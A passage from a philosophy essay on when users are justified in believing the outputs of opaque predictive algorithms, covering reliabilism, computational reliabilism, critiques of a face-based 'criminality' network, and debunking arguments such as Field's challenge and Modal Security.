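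The experiment and Zalabardo's suspicion weaken an argument that starts from the bare judgment about Truetemp more than they weaken BonJour's. BonJour did not think common sense was a strong test of a theory of knowledge. His argument depends on whether it is irresponsible to believe as Norman does, and a survey about Charles cannot settle that.

### From Norman to the user of a machine

BonJour gives Norman a second belief, formed in an ordinary way, that the attorney general is in Chicago. BonJour thinks that if Norman had to bet on one of the two beliefs, it would be rational to choose the one about the attorney general. This seems right, although the belief about the president is actually the safer bet. But suppose a neighbour has written down several hundred of Norman's hunches, checked them against the newspapers and found them reliable. She should bet on the belief about the president.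 BonJour accepts that an outside observer who knew about Norman's power could use him as an instrument, like a thermometer.

In this comparison, the machine is in Norman's place and the user is in the neighbour's. A doctor who has read a sound trial of EchoNext has inductive evidence: the program did well on many past patients, so it will probably do well on similar ones. She does not know how it works, just as the neighbour does not know how clairvoyance works. Norman could acquire the same kind of evidence by keeping a diary of his hunches and whether they were right. He would then have a reason to trust them, even though he still would not know how they arise.

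Whether the user has good evidence that the process is reliable is therefore a separate question from whether anyone has explained the process to her, though the two are easy to confuse. In the table, "known" means that she has good evidence of reliability.

| Reliability | Process | Example | Reliabilist's verdict | Internalist's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Explained | An engineer reads a thermometer that she designed and tested | Justified | Justified |
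| Known | Unexplained | A doctor relies on EchoNext after reading a sound trial; the neighbour relies on Norman | Justified | Justified |
| Not known | Explained | A nurse adds up points on a printed checklist that nobody has compared with what happened to patients | Unjustified, unless the explanation gives her good grounds to expect accuracy | The same |
| Not known | Unexplained | Norman trusts his hunch; Bertrand trusts the strange app on his phone | Disputed for Norman; unjustified for Bertrand | Unjustified |

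The nurse can follow every step of her checklist and still have no idea whether patients with high scores get worse, because the checklist gives her no reason to think its rules are good. An explanation sometimes provides such a reason. For example, someone who understands how mercury expands has a reason to trust a mercury thermometer before testing it.

An internalist has no objection in principle to trusting an unexplained process that is known to be reliable. BonJour asked for a reason to trust the process, and the trial is a reason the doctor can cite. If the program is right, that is therefore no accident from her standpoint.

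Little of the original dispute over Norman carries over to machines. Internalists and externalists disagree about him because his clairvoyance gives him his belief directly, without any inference. Most users of a machine must infer something from its output, and both sides ask whether the premises of that inference are good.

Internalists and reliabilists still disagree in some cases. Suppose the doctor read the trial three years ago and now remembers only that the program works. Goldman holds that memory can preserve her justification. An internalist has to find something she can access now, perhaps her sense that she once had good grounds. Or suppose the trial was well run but its result was a fluke, and the program is no better than chance. An internalist will say that her belief about a patient is justified because she used good evidence properly. Simple reliabilism may imply that it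 is not justified, depending on how broadly we describe her process. If the process is "learning from well-run trials", it is reliable and the two sides agree.

Simple reliabilism faces an old problem, which Beddor illustrates with the case of Renée. Her experiences are exactly like an ordinary person's, but a demon causes them, and nearly all her beliefs about her surroundings are false. Most people think her beliefs are justified anyway. If they are right, justification does not require a reliable process.

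Internalists have their own difficulty, because each reason seems to need a further reason. The doctor trusts the program because of the trial, the trial because of the ultrasound scans that confirmed the diagnoses, and the scans because of earlier comparisons with what surgeons found. If each belief needs support from another justified belief, the chain must go on forever, return to its start or stop at a belief with no support. BonJour first held that beliefs could support one another in a circle, but he later gave that up and held that some beliefs rest directly on experience. An externalist such as Armstrong can end the chain at a perceptual belief that is in fact reliable, even if the perceiver has no evidence that it is. The disagreement makes little practical difference to the doctor, since both sides let her chain end with someone's direct observation of a heart.

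In practice, the quality of the doctor's evidence matters more. The trial must have compared the program's outputs with something independent, such as ultrasound. If she assumed that each output was correct and counted it as a success, she would be reasoning in a circle, which philosophers call bootstrapping. An internalist and a reliabilist can agree that the patients in the trial must also resemble hers. A critic might still refuse to trust the program with any patient until she knows why it works. Her objection differs from BonJour's because she accepts that the doctor has a reason but denies that this kind of reason is good enough.

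## How computational reliabilism applies the theory to algorithms

A doctor who trusts EchoNext because of a trial needs a way to judge whether the trial and whatever else she knows about the program are enough to justify her trust. Goldman offered little help, since on his theory a belief can be justified even if nobody has shown that the process behind it is reliable. Computational reliabilism, which the philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek developed for computer simulations, is an attempt to fill this gap. Durán has since extended it to neural networks and, with the bioethicist Karin Jongsma, to medicine.

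### The principle and its four sources

In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) apply a version of Goldman's principle to simulations. They argue that a person is justified in believing a claim about a simulation's results if the belief results from the simulation and the simulation is reliable. They reject the sceptical argument that people must check every step behind a result before they may believe it. Under that requirement, nobody would be justified in believing the result of a simulation with billions of steps.

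Durán and Formanek's main change to Goldman's theory is to move the process from the believer's head to a computer. If the principle covered every kind of program, Bertrand would be justified in believing the strange app on his phone as long as it happened to be reliable. Goldman's restrictions were meant to avoid such verdicts. Durán and Formanek need another way to avoid them, so they turn to people's reasons for calling a program reliable, and they list four sources of such reasons.

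They consider *verification and validation* the strongest. Verification checks whether a program correctly solves the equations it was written to solve. Validation compares its results with measurements of the world. A weather program could solve its equations perfectly and still give bad forecasts if the equations leave out something important about clouds.

*Robustness analysis* compares models that were built in different ways. If they give the same result, that result is less likely to be an accident of one model's simplifications. Durán and Formanek give the example of Marco Ajelli and colleagues, who compared two simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts, while the other divided the population into grid cells and assumed that people within a cell mixed evenly. The epidemic peaked at nearly the same time in both. It infected a larger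 share of the population in the grid model, by 5–10%, and the researchers could trace the difference to that model's cruder treatment of contacts. But both simulations used the same starting conditions, so if those were wrong, both could have given the same wrong date for the peak.

*A history of successes and failures* also counts, because programmers keep techniques that have worked and drop those that have not. Such a history can mislead when conditions change. Durán describes how engineers reused software from the Ariane 4 rocket in Ariane 5 without properly checking that it suited the new rocket's flight. About 37 seconds after launch, Ariane 5 veered off course and destroyed itself, because a number related to its horizontal speed was too large for the format the old software used to store it.

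*Expert knowledge* is needed to choose a model's assumptions and to notice when a result is outside the plausible range. On its own it is weak evidence of reliability, since experts can have idiosyncratic views. Durán and Formanek give it more weight in climate science, where validation data are scarce.

These sources are better suited to simulations than to neural networks. EchoNext has no specified equations to solve, so verification can show only that the training code and arithmetic work as intended. Experts are also less able to identify implausible outputs, as when REDMOD flags a scan that looks normal to a radiologist. Evidence that a trained network is reliable must therefore come mostly from validation.

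### Whether the theory is still externalist

The sources can themselves be unreliable. Durán and Formanek mention a well-known model of how neighbourhoods become segregated, which starts from a random arrangement of households. If a fault in the program that generates the arrangement makes it non-random, researchers cannot trust the results, however good the rest of the simulation is. Trust in a result therefore depends on a chain of reliable processes.

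Goldman did not require the believer to know anything about such a chain. Durán and Formanek think this leaves the practice of science unexplained, because scientists put great effort into testing their methods and arguing about the tests. They therefore bring back part of the JJ principle, which holds that a method yields justified beliefs only if the method is justified too. A researcher can get a justified belief from a reliable simulation without meeting this demand, but if she holds that a particular verification procedure is reliable, she has to give reasons. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where the chain of reasons ends.

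If she has no such reasons, her belief in the result may still be justified, and she may lack justification only for a separate belief about the procedure. The theory is then still externalist, but it has no answer to the case of Bertrand. Alternatively, her belief in the result may be unjustified too. That gives the right verdict on Bertrand, but a defender of the theory would have to concede much of what BonJour wanted.

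Durán's statements differ on whether a justified believer needs access to reasons for trusting an algorithm. In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) defines a belief in an algorithm's output as justified when a reliable algorithmic system generated that output, and the definition does not mention the believer's reasons. But in the summary of an earlier manuscript, Durán wrote that people have justification "when we have identified the appropriate reliability indicators", which requires access to those indicators. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, call the theory a hybrid because it relies both on actual reliability and on reasons that a responsible person can give for it. That seems the best description of how Durán and Formanek use the theory.

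Part of the confusion comes from two meanings of "external". Durán contrasts his theory with transparency, the view that people justify an output by showing how the algorithm's inner workings led to it. He calls his own view externalist because it relies on tests, experts and institutions outside the algorithm. But internalists in epistemology require only that what justifies a belief be accessible to the person who holds it. A trial report that the doctor has read is accessible to her, even though it is outside EchoNext. A person can therefore reject transparency and still be an internalist.

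### Three types of indicator

In the 2026 chapter, Durán replaces the four sources with an open-ended list of reliability indicators. These are tests, methods, practices and institutions that give grounds for calling an algorithm reliable. He sorts them into three types.

*Technical performance* covers how well people have built and tested the program. For example, they might compare its forecast of how a patient's disease will progress with the records of earlier patients who had the same form of the disease.

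*Computer-based scientific practice* concerns whether the program uses accepted concepts and theories. In 2020 Peter Richardson and his colleagues used BenevolentAI, a drug-search system, to look for existing medicines that might help against COVID-19, and it picked out the arthritis drug baricitinib. The system used a map of known relations between diseases, genes and drugs. Durán imagines a second system that suggests the same drug from patterns in data alone, and he thinks researchers would be less justified in believing its suggestion.

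*Social assessment* is the scrutiny an output receives from other scientists and the public. After Richardson's team announced its result, Ennio Favalli and others warned that baricitinib might weaken the body's defences against viruses and harm patients with poor immunity. According to Durán, Richardson largely agreed, research continued, and further laboratory tests supported his belief in the drug.

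Durán holds that no single indicator guarantees reliability and that even good technical performance and good science together are not enough. He offers no rule for weighing indicators that conflict, so a doctor whose program has an excellent trial but little theory behind it cannot use his list to decide whether to believe the output.

It is also unclear how the indicators relate to reliability. Durán defines a reliable system as one that produces true outputs most of the time, so a program that does this over the relevant range is reliable whether or not scientists have debated it. Debate cannot change how many of last year's outputs were true, but it can provide evidence about that number. It can also improve future reliability, for instance by persuading hospitals to stop using a program on patients for whom it works badly. The indicators therefore make most sense as evidence of reliability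 and as ways of improving it.

### The network that judged faces

Durán's main example is a neural network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang presented in 2016. They trained it on more than 1,850 identity photographs to sort faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal". About 1,120 of the photographs showed people with no criminal convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted of crimes or were wanted for them. Wu and Zhang reported a score of 0.9540. They also announced a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals", according to which law-abiding people's faces resemble one another more than criminals' faces do.

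Durán takes the score to mean that the network classified about 95% of the faces correctly, but that is a mistake. The score is an AUC, short for "area under the curve", which measures how well a program ranks cases. If $s$ is the score that the network gives to a face, and ties are rare enough to ignore, then

$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{\text{criminal}} > s_{\text{non-criminal}}).$$

So if someone picks one photograph at random from each group, the network gives the criminal's photograph the higher score about 95% of the time. The share of faces it classifies correctly also depends on the cut-off above which it calls a face criminal. Suppose three criminals get scores of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30, and three other people get 0.25, 0.20 and 0.10. Every criminal ranks above every non-criminal, so the AUC is a perfect 1. But with a cut-off of 0.5, the network calls all six people non-criminal and is right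 about only three of them.

Even a network that did classify 95% of each group correctly could be wrong about most of the people it flagged. In a town of 10,000 adults, 100 of them criminals, it would flag 95 criminals and 495 other people, so only about 16% of those flagged would be criminals. This problem doesn't show up in Wu and Zhang's collection because roughly four in ten of the people in it were criminals.

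Wu and Zhang tested whether their network had merely memorised its examples. They assigned the labels "criminal" and "non-criminal" to the photographs at random and trained the network again. Its accuracy fell to 48%, and it was wrong about half the time on each label, as one would expect from guessing. This is good evidence that, with the real labels, the network had found a real difference between the two sets of photographs, but not that the difference was in the faces. If, say, the photographs of criminals had come from a different kind of camera, the network could have learned to recognise the camera. Random labels would have removed that clue too, so the test would have given the same result. Durán reports that Wu and Zhang took account of lighting, angle, exposure and clothing, but a test with random labels cannot show that they accounted for every such difference.

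### Why Durán rejects the score

Durán argues, for several reasons, that Wu and Zhang are not justified in believing, judging from his face, that someone is a criminal, however accurate the network is.

He argues that using the score to justify the output is circular, because the justification relies on the same functions that computed the output. But the score is an AUC, which is calculated by comparing the outputs with labels, and these labels came from records of who was convicted or wanted, not from the network. The comparison is therefore not circular. It would be if Wu and Zhang had counted each output as a success just because the network produced it. The labels may still be poor, since courts make mistakes and a wanted person may be innocent.

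A better argument is that researchers can manufacture high accuracy. They choose the data and many of the network's settings, such as the number of layers, and can keep adjusting them until the score is high. The network may then be less accurate on new people. Durán wonders whether it would do as well on a larger and more varied collection. A reliabilist can accept this argument without changing her theory, because it gives her a reason to doubt that the network is reliable beyond the cases Wu and Zhang tested.

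Durán also compares the network to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the positions of the planets well but was wrong about how they move. The comparison is a good objection to the "law of normality", a claim about what criminals' faces are like, but a weaker objection to believing the network's individual outputs. An astronomer who used Ptolemy's tables could be justified in expecting Mars to appear in a certain part of the sky, even though he was wrong to think it circled the Earth.

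Durán's remaining reason is that the network has no connection with what is known about crime. Whether someone counts as a criminal depends on laws, and the causes of crime are partly social and economic, but the network contains no theory or model of these. Durán calls such work "just a bunch of data analysis" and thinks it rarely deserves scientific credit.

This could mean that Durán's verdict still rests on reliability, and that theory helps people predict which new cases a good score applies to. Courts convict people for what they have done, under laws that differ between places and change over time, and we know of no good reason why a face should reveal any of this. So we should expect the network to have found something peculiar to the collection, and to do worse elsewhere. By contrast, doctors know that heart disease can alter the heart's electrical activity, so it is not surprising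 that EchoNext can find signs of it in an ECG.

But "however accurate" suggests a stronger claim. Suppose researchers tested such a network for decades, in many countries, on photographs they had taken themselves, and it was nearly always right. A reliabilist would have to accept that its outputs could justify belief, although she might still think it outrageous to arrest anyone based on them. If Durán would still deny that they could justify belief, he is also requiring the output to make theoretical sense, and that requirement would count against the alchemists' trust in litmus too.

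The wording of Durán's chapter, *Beyond transparency* (2025), moved towards the stronger view between preprint and publication. The preprint said that reliability is "not exclusively" assessed by high predictive accuracy, and the published version drops "exclusively". This may be only an editing change, because both versions list high accuracy among the technical indicators. Durán also allows that outputs from pure data analysis can be justified if scientists assess them afterwards, for example in clinical trials. A clinical trial can show that a drug works without showing why, so this exception fits the view that theory is one kind of evidence among others. That view is the more defensible version of his position, and it is enough to reject Wu and Zhang's claims.

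### Three challenges

The philosopher Ramón Alvarado doubts that computational reliabilism can do what its supporters want. In *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (2024), Alvarado raises problems concerning the transmission of warrant, the internal features of artefacts, and opacity about errors.

Computational reliabilism needs to explain how an indicator gives an algorithm warrant, which is whatever makes it reasonable to rely on something. Durán suggests, without insisting on it, that some indicators may have a "reliability-conferring property." This invites the objection that an excellent team using sound mathematics can still write a bad program, and that the software from Ariane 4 lost its reliability when engineers moved it to another rocket. The theory can answer this if its supporters treat indicators only as evidence, because then no property has to pass from the team to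 the program. A team's reputation is weak evidence about its new program, and a test of the whole program under the conditions of use is much stronger evidence.

The problem about internal features is that it may be impossible to account for an algorithm's reliability only from outside. Artefacts such as mercury thermometers are reliable because of what they are made of and how they work. Durán and Formanek's own list of indicators supports this objection. Verification involves checking the code, and nobody can tell whether a program uses accepted theories without knowing something about what it contains. Supporters of the theory should therefore give up the claim that all the indicators are external to the algorithm. They can keep their main claim, because it is much easier to know how engineers built a network and what data they trained it on than to trace how it reached each output.

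Opacity about errors is harder to deal with. A trial can show how often a program is wrong without showing when or why. A doctor who knows EchoNext's accuracy does not know which patients it gets wrong. If she knew what those patients had in common, she could disregard the program's output for similar patients.

Durán's partial answer is to trace an error to an indicator that was inadequate, incorrect or missing. For example, the program NarxCare wrongly flagged a patient as a drug misuser because the records listed prescriptions for her pets under her name. Nobody had considered this possibility when judging the program reliable. People could diagnose the error without following the program's calculations, but only after it had happened, and only because a list of prescriptions is easy to read. When EchoNext is wrong about a trace, a doctor may have no similar oddity to find. Computational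 reliabilism can justify her belief that errors are rare among certain patients, but it gives her no general way to recognise an error.

### The user, the stakes and the certifiers

Schmidt and Blatt accept much of the theory but think it takes too little account of the people who use the machines. They work with KIARA, a project to develop a rescue robot to explore places that may contain a radioactive bomb. A police officer steers the robot remotely and reads its map of the radiation.

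The officer's belief depends on both the map and how she interprets it. Schmidt and Blatt report that the current map is designed for radiation from solid objects, so it may mislead her in a laboratory where the source is not solid. Suppose the robot takes 100 readings and 90 are right, but only 12 of the 20 readings from contaminated laboratories are right. An untrained officer who believes every reading is right 90% of the time. A trained officer who ignores the laboratory readings believes the other 80, of which 78 are right, so she is right 97.5% of the time. The trained officer's way of forming beliefs is more reliable, even though the robot is the same in both cases.

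Schmidt and Blatt conclude that the process has to include the human user. Durán now also says that the process extends beyond the algorithm to the setting in which people design, use and maintain it. This change brings the theory closer to Goldman's. It now implies the same verdict on Bertrand, because his readiness to believe unknown apps is part of the process.

They next argue that the higher the moral stakes, the more reliable a process has to be. They draw on a debate about pragmatic encroachment, the idea that practical stakes can affect whether a person knows something. In the standard example, you drive past your bank on a Friday, see a long queue, and decide to come back on Saturday because you remember that the bank is open then. If a delay would cost you only a small fine, people tend to say that you know the bank will be open. If a delay would be disastrous, they tend to say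 that you don't know and should check, although your memory is equally good in both cases.

If this is right, a doctor considering a scan could be justified in believing that her patient has heart disease, then lose that justification when she considers surgery, without learning anything new. Many philosophers find this hard to accept and would say that her belief is as well supported as before, but that surgery requires stronger support than a scan. On either view, people should demand more evidence when mistakes are worse. Schmidt and Blatt add that people should look separately at false alarms and missed cases, and at how errors fall on different social groups, because a single rate of true beliefs can hide these differences.

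Schmidt and Blatt's last proposal concerns people who cannot judge the evidence themselves. Hundreds of developers may have contributed to the robot's software, and the officer has no way to check their work. She needs to rely on certifiers, institutions that test such systems against accepted standards and are themselves open to criticism. Most doctors are in the same position with EchoNext. They can justifiably cite its clearance by the Food and Drug Administration if they have good reason to trust the agency.

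This extends the chain of reasons that Durán and Formanek left open, because somebody has to check the certifiers. Schmidt and Blatt think people in liberal democracies can usually trust certifiers, partly because free speech makes it easier to expose misconduct. Even so, a certificate may not be good evidence for every use of a program. A doctor still has to know which uses and patients the certifier considered, and she should not treat the certificate as proof that the program is accurate enough to justify outright belief.

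Certifiers need information from a system's makers. Schmidt and Blatt want them to receive a "construction model", a document that describes the system's main parts, how they work together, what problems the developers expect and what they have done about them. Schmidt and Blatt concede that the theory therefore cannot avoid every question about transparency. For the radiation map, such a document can warn the officer about sources that are not solid, because the engineers know about that limitation. EchoNext's makers can describe their training data and the groups of patients for whom the program has done badly, but they cannot list misleading features of a trace that nobody has discovered.

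## Why unexplained accuracy may itself be a ground for doubt

A doctor who has read a sound trial of EchoNext and knows that regulators cleared it may still be uneasy because nobody can explain why it is right. Some philosophers think such unease can be reasonable. They argue that a person who learns that nothing could explain the accuracy of her beliefs has a reason to give them up. They developed this argument for mathematics, where experts seem very accurate although it is hard to see what connects their beliefs to the mathematical facts.

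### Field's challenge

Paul Benacerraf raised the problem in 1973. He thought that people can know only about things to which they have some causal relation. If numbers are real objects outside space and time, they cannot cause anything, so people could not know about them. Clarke-Doane (2016), in *What Is the Benacerraf Problem?*, reports that almost all philosophers have since rejected that causal requirement, partly because it does not fit knowledge of general truths.

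In 1989 Hartry Field let his opponents assume that numbers exist and that people have good reasons to believe in them, such as their usefulness in science. He then asked how mathematicians' beliefs come to match the facts about numbers so well. He argued that if it appears "in principle impossible to explain this", that tends to undermine the belief in numbers, whatever reasons people had for it.

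Field's challenge does not require anyone to have the explanation already. Clarke-Doane points out that this requirement would be too strict even for eyesight. The explanation may also rely on the beliefs it explains. For example, scientists use their eyes to study eyes. Their findings would not convince someone who doubted all perception, but they give everyone else some support for trusting their sight.

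Schechter (2010), in *The Reliability Challenge and the Epistemology of Logic*, raises the same challenge for logic and lists the possible answers. The beliefs may depend on the facts, as a belief that it is raining normally depends on the rain. The facts may depend on the beliefs, as when depositors expect a bank to fail and so make it fail. A third factor may produce both, as low air pressure produces both a falling barometer and a storm. Or being right may be trivial because any answer would have been correct. None of these seems to work for logic if its truths are objective and nobody learns them by perception.

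We can outline an answer of the first kind for heart disease, because the disease affects the trace that the program reads. Nothing suggests that a full explanation is impossible. So Field's challenge, as he stated it, gives the uneasy doctor no reason to stop believing the program.

Schechter's main contribution is to separate two questions about any reliable mechanism. The operational question is how the mechanism's workings make it reliable. For eyesight, the answer describes how light travels from objects to the eye and how the visual system processes it. The etiological question is how people came to have a reliable mechanism. For eyesight, the answer is that ancestors who saw their surroundings correctly were more likely to survive and have children.

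Schechter thinks the operational question, how a method works so that it is reliable, is easy to answer for logic. People reason by rules that can never lead from truth to falsehood, such as inferring "it is raining" from "it is raining and it is cold". It is harder to explain how people came to have good rules instead of bad ones. Trained networks present the opposite difficulty, since their makers know how they became accurate but not how they work.

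### The explanatory constraint and Modal Security

Field left open why a missing explanation should undermine a belief. In *Against Minimalist Responses to Moral Debunking Arguments*, Korman and Locke (2020) address this question with the example of a magic 8-ball, a toy that displays random answers. Someone consults it to find out who has a crush on her, then realises it is only a toy. She should give up the beliefs she got from it, and they think the reason is simply that the facts about who likes her had no influence on what she believed.

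Korman and Locke suggest that a person must give up a belief if she thinks it neither explains nor is explained by any facts in the domain it is about. The simplest version of their principle would require her to give up any belief that she thinks has no such connection to the particular fact it is about. That version is too strict, because someone who sees a fire in the fireplace can reasonably believe that smoke is coming out of the chimney, although the smoke did not cause her belief. The weaker version allows this belief because earlier observations of smoke and chimneys helped to produce it.

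Defenders of the explanatory constraint admit that they still have to say which domains a belief is about. If the belief that the sun will set in the west tomorrow is partly about the future, it fails the constraint, since tomorrow's events cannot explain today's beliefs. Many predictors make claims about the future, and unless this problem is solved, the constraint would rule out believing any of those claims.

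The opposing view is that a missing explanation matters only when it shows that a person could easily have been wrong. *Modal Security* (Clarke-Doane and Baras, 2019) defends the principle that evidence undermines a belief only if it gives a reason to doubt that the belief is sensitive or safe. Undermining evidence casts doubt on a belief's support, as the nurse's remark about the misplaced electrodes did.

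A belief is sensitive if the person, using the same method, would not have held it if it were false. Suppose a nurse takes a patient's temperature with a thermometer that is stuck at 37.0 degrees, and the patient's temperature happens to be 37.0. Her belief is true but not sensitive, because she would have believed the same thing if the patient had a fever.

A belief is safe if the person could not easily have gone wrong about it, or about sufficiently similar matters, using the same method. If the nurse's thermometer gives random readings and happens to show the right one, her belief is unsafe because the thermometer could easily have shown 38.5. The clause about similar matters covers cases like a bad rule for working out restaurant tips that happens to give the right answer for one bill. A diner who uses the rule on that bill will always get the right answer, but the belief is unsafe because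 the rule could easily have given a wrong answer for a similar bill.

Both definitions hold the method fixed because of cases like one that the philosopher Robert Nozick described. A grandmother looks at her grandson and sees that he is well. If he had been ill, his parents would have kept him away and told her he was fine, so she would still have believed he was well. But she would have relied on their word rather than her eyes, so the belief she formed by looking at him can still be sensitive.

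Mathematicians can use Modal Security to reply to Field. On the usual theory, a true belief about numbers is automatically sensitive, because it could not have been false. It is also safe if people could not easily have come to believe something else, and Clarke-Doane suggests that evolution may have made some basic mathematical beliefs inevitable. He concedes that this is speculative, since evolution more clearly favours correct beliefs about nearby objects than beliefs about pure mathematics. If he is right, the lack of an explanation gives mathematicians no reason to doubt that their beliefs are sensitive and safe, and so does not undermine those beliefs.

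Korman and Locke reply with the case of Jack, who believes that protons cause certain streaks in a cloud chamber, a device that makes the paths of particles visible. Some Martians told him so, only because they like the sound of the word "proton". A law of Martian psychology ensures that they would not easily have said anything else. When Jack learns all this, he reasons that protons cause the streaks, that the laws of physics could not easily have been different, and that he could not easily have believed otherwise. He concludes that his belief is safe. Korman and Locke think that he should obviously give up the belief, and that Modal Security cannot explain why.

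Clarke-Doane and Baras answer a similar case in which Jan uses a trusted computer to find out which numbers are prime. He then learns that it was stuck for the last ten numbers and would have called any number prime. All ten happened to be prime. Jan should stop relying on those answers, even though those ten numbers could not have failed to be prime. Clarke-Doane and Baras explain that his beliefs are unsafe because he could easily have entered a number that was not prime, such as 91, and the computer would have misled him.

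The same reply seems to work for Jack, because Martians who choose words by their sound would easily mislead him about other streaks. But it works only if his method is described as "believing Martians who choose words by their sound" rather than "believing Martians about protons". Clarke-Doane and Baras accept that nobody has settled how to describe methods, which is the generality problem Goldman faced. A defender of Modal Security can therefore often get the verdict she wants by choosing the description. *Debunking, epistemic achievement, and undermining defeat* raises a different objection, that Modal Security is false if knowledge is an achievement that comes from the knower's intellectual virtues.

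Whichever side is right about Jack, his defense fails because it is bootstrapping. After learning that he had no good reason for his belief about protons, he uses that same belief to show that it is safe.

### Three situations

People who complain that nobody can explain a predictor's accuracy may mean that nobody has found the explanation yet, that there is none, or that the likely explanation is a bad one.

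None of these principles requires a user to give up her belief merely because nobody has yet explained the predictor's accuracy. Field asked only that an explanation not appear impossible. Modal Security requires a positive reason to doubt that the belief is safe or sensitive, and not knowing how a machine works is not by itself such a reason. The explanatory constraint applies only to someone who thinks that the relevant facts had no influence on her belief, and a doctor can think that heart disease influences EchoNext's predictions without knowing how.

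Evidence that no explanation exists is more serious, but it is hard to find for a machine that is often right, because a long record of success is itself evidence that some explanation exists. Suppose a program correctly diagnoses 20 patients in a row, half of them ill, and technicians then discover that nobody had connected it to the ECG machine. Guessing would produce such a record about once in a million attempts, since $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$. The program more likely got its information some other way, for example from a booking system that listed each patient's clinic.

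If the program had just been guessing, the doctor should ignore its next answer. Modal Security allows this, because a guess could easily have been wrong. The explanatory constraint does not require her to ignore the answer, because she infers from the record that it is probably right, and facts about earlier patients' hearts helped to produce that record, just as past fires helped to produce the belief about smoke. Korman and Locke can say that she has some other reason to give up her belief, but the obvious reason is that guessing is unreliable. Modal Security therefore seems more useful for people who rely on a track record.

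The booking system's accuracy can be explained, but the explanation gives more reason for doubt than having none would. If most patients from the heart clinic were ill, the program could do well by reading the clinic's name, but it would be useless at a hospital where everyone came from the same clinic. Researchers call such successes Clever Hans predictions, after a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was responding to small movements people made when it reached the right number, and that it failed when the questioner did not know the answer.

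The table gives the verdict on a user's belief about a new case.

| What the user learns | Field's challenge | Explanatory constraint | Modal Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has explained the accuracy yet | No defeat | No defeat | No defeat |
| No explanation exists | Defeat | Defeat only if she thinks no relevant facts influenced her belief | Allows defeat, because she could easily be wrong |
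| The explanation does not carry over to the new case | No defeat, since there is an explanation | Usually no defeat | Allows defeat, for the same reason |

The table lists Modal Security as "allows defeat" because the principle gives a necessary condition for evidence to undermine a belief, not a sufficient one. Clarke-Doane and Baras describe a case in which evidence meets the condition without undermining the belief. You learn that a mad scientist rolled a die and would have put your brain in a vat if it had landed on anything but six. It landed on six. You could easily have had false beliefs about your hands, but you need not start doubting that you have them. You know how the die landed, whereas a doctor usually does not know whether her patient is one of those the program gets wrong.

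Field's challenge therefore leaves out the main danger of relying on a predictor, which is that the explanation for its accuracy may hold only for past patients. This should worry the doctor more than having no explanation.

### What training explains

Training gives a general explanation of why a network is accurate. Let $x_i$ be the ECG of patient $i$, $y_i$ the result of the patient's ultrasound and $h(x_i)$ the network's output. A function $L$ measures how far the output is from the result. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average error over $n$ examples:

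$$E(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(h(x_i), y_i\big).$$

The ultrasound results depend on the state of the patients' hearts, and the model's weights depend on the ultrasound results. The match between the model's output and disease is therefore not mysterious in the way Field described. Training explains how the model became reliable (Schechter's etiological question), much as evolution explains how eyesight did.

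Training explains why the network is usually right about patients like those in the examples, but it does not answer the operational question of what the network responded to in this patient's trace. If the network responded to something the patient would have had even with a healthy heart, a belief based on the flag is not sensitive.

The same gap explains Duede's point that networks with equal scores can behave very differently in use. Suppose two networks, $h_1$ and $h_2$, give the same output for every example. Then

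$$E(h_1) = E(h_2),$$

however much they differ about other patients. Imagine that everyone with a thickened heart wall in the examples was over 70 and everyone else was younger. One network might respond to signs of thickening and the other to signs of age. Both would have a perfect record, and the examples could not show which was better. In a clinic for young athletes, the network that responded to age would miss every case.

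Developers usually test a network on cases that they kept out of its training, which shows that it has not merely memorised its examples. But the network could still be using a shortcut based on age if the test patients came from the same hospital and had the same pattern of age and disease. Arguments about training cannot establish how often networks fail in new places, so this has to be measured.

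Eyesight has similar limits, but people know more about them. Evolution explains why human eyes are reliable on land in daylight, but it takes optics to explain why a straight stick looks bent when half of it is under water. Light changes direction as it leaves the water, and anyone who knows this can predict when their eyes will mislead them. An operational explanation of a network could help a doctor in the same way by showing where the network stops being accurate.

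Tests could replace such an explanation if they covered enough kinds of cases. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) objects that nobody knows how to judge when the evidence is sufficient and diverse enough. It mentions adversarial inputs, in which an alteration that may be too small for a person to notice drastically changes the output. These inputs show that a network can respond very differently to two cases that look alike to a doctor, so she cannot rely on her own sense of which patients resemble those in the trial. They do not show that a program would easily go wrong in a clinic, because researchers usually have to search for such inputs.

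Even with an explanation, EchoNext's outputs would not be safe in the strict sense, because the program is wrong about roughly a quarter of patients and a doctor who uses it could easily be wrong about the next one. Beddor notes that a safe belief has to be true, so safety is better suited to a theory of knowledge than to one of justification. A doctor who believes only that a flagged patient probably has the disease needs a weaker assurance, that the program succeeds at about its usual rate for patients like this one. If the program relies on a shortcut, the doctor loses this assurance too.

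### What a fuller explanation could add

In 2020 the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguished three ways a computer system can be transparent. Functional transparency is knowledge of the general procedure the system follows. Structural transparency is knowledge of how its code carries out that procedure. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when the system ran on a particular occasion, including the data and the machine involved.

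A trained network can be transparent in some ways but not in others. Its makers can read the code and record every multiplication in a given run. This would help them find out whether a computer fault had corrupted the output or someone had loaded the wrong patient's trace. But they lack functional transparency, because nobody can state the procedure by which the weights turn a trace into a diagnosis. They would need to know that procedure to tell whether the network responds to disease or to age.

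Emily Sullivan argued in 2022 that the main obstacle to understanding the world through a network is a lack of evidence connecting the model with the phenomenon, not ignorance of the model's inner workings. She contrasts a network that classifies skin lesions with one meant to infer people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Doctors already have good evidence that a lesion's appearance is connected with cancer, so the first network can help them understand something about the disease. There is no comparable evidence linking faces to sexual orientation, and a complete account of the second network's calculations would not supply it.

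Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, develop the point for explanations that researchers produce after a network has been trained. Researchers establish that a model is reliable by comparing its predictions with what happens, and that an explanation of the model is faithful by comparing it with the model. Neither comparison tests whether the model reaches its results in the way the phenomenon does, even if the model never errs and the explanation is perfectly faithful.

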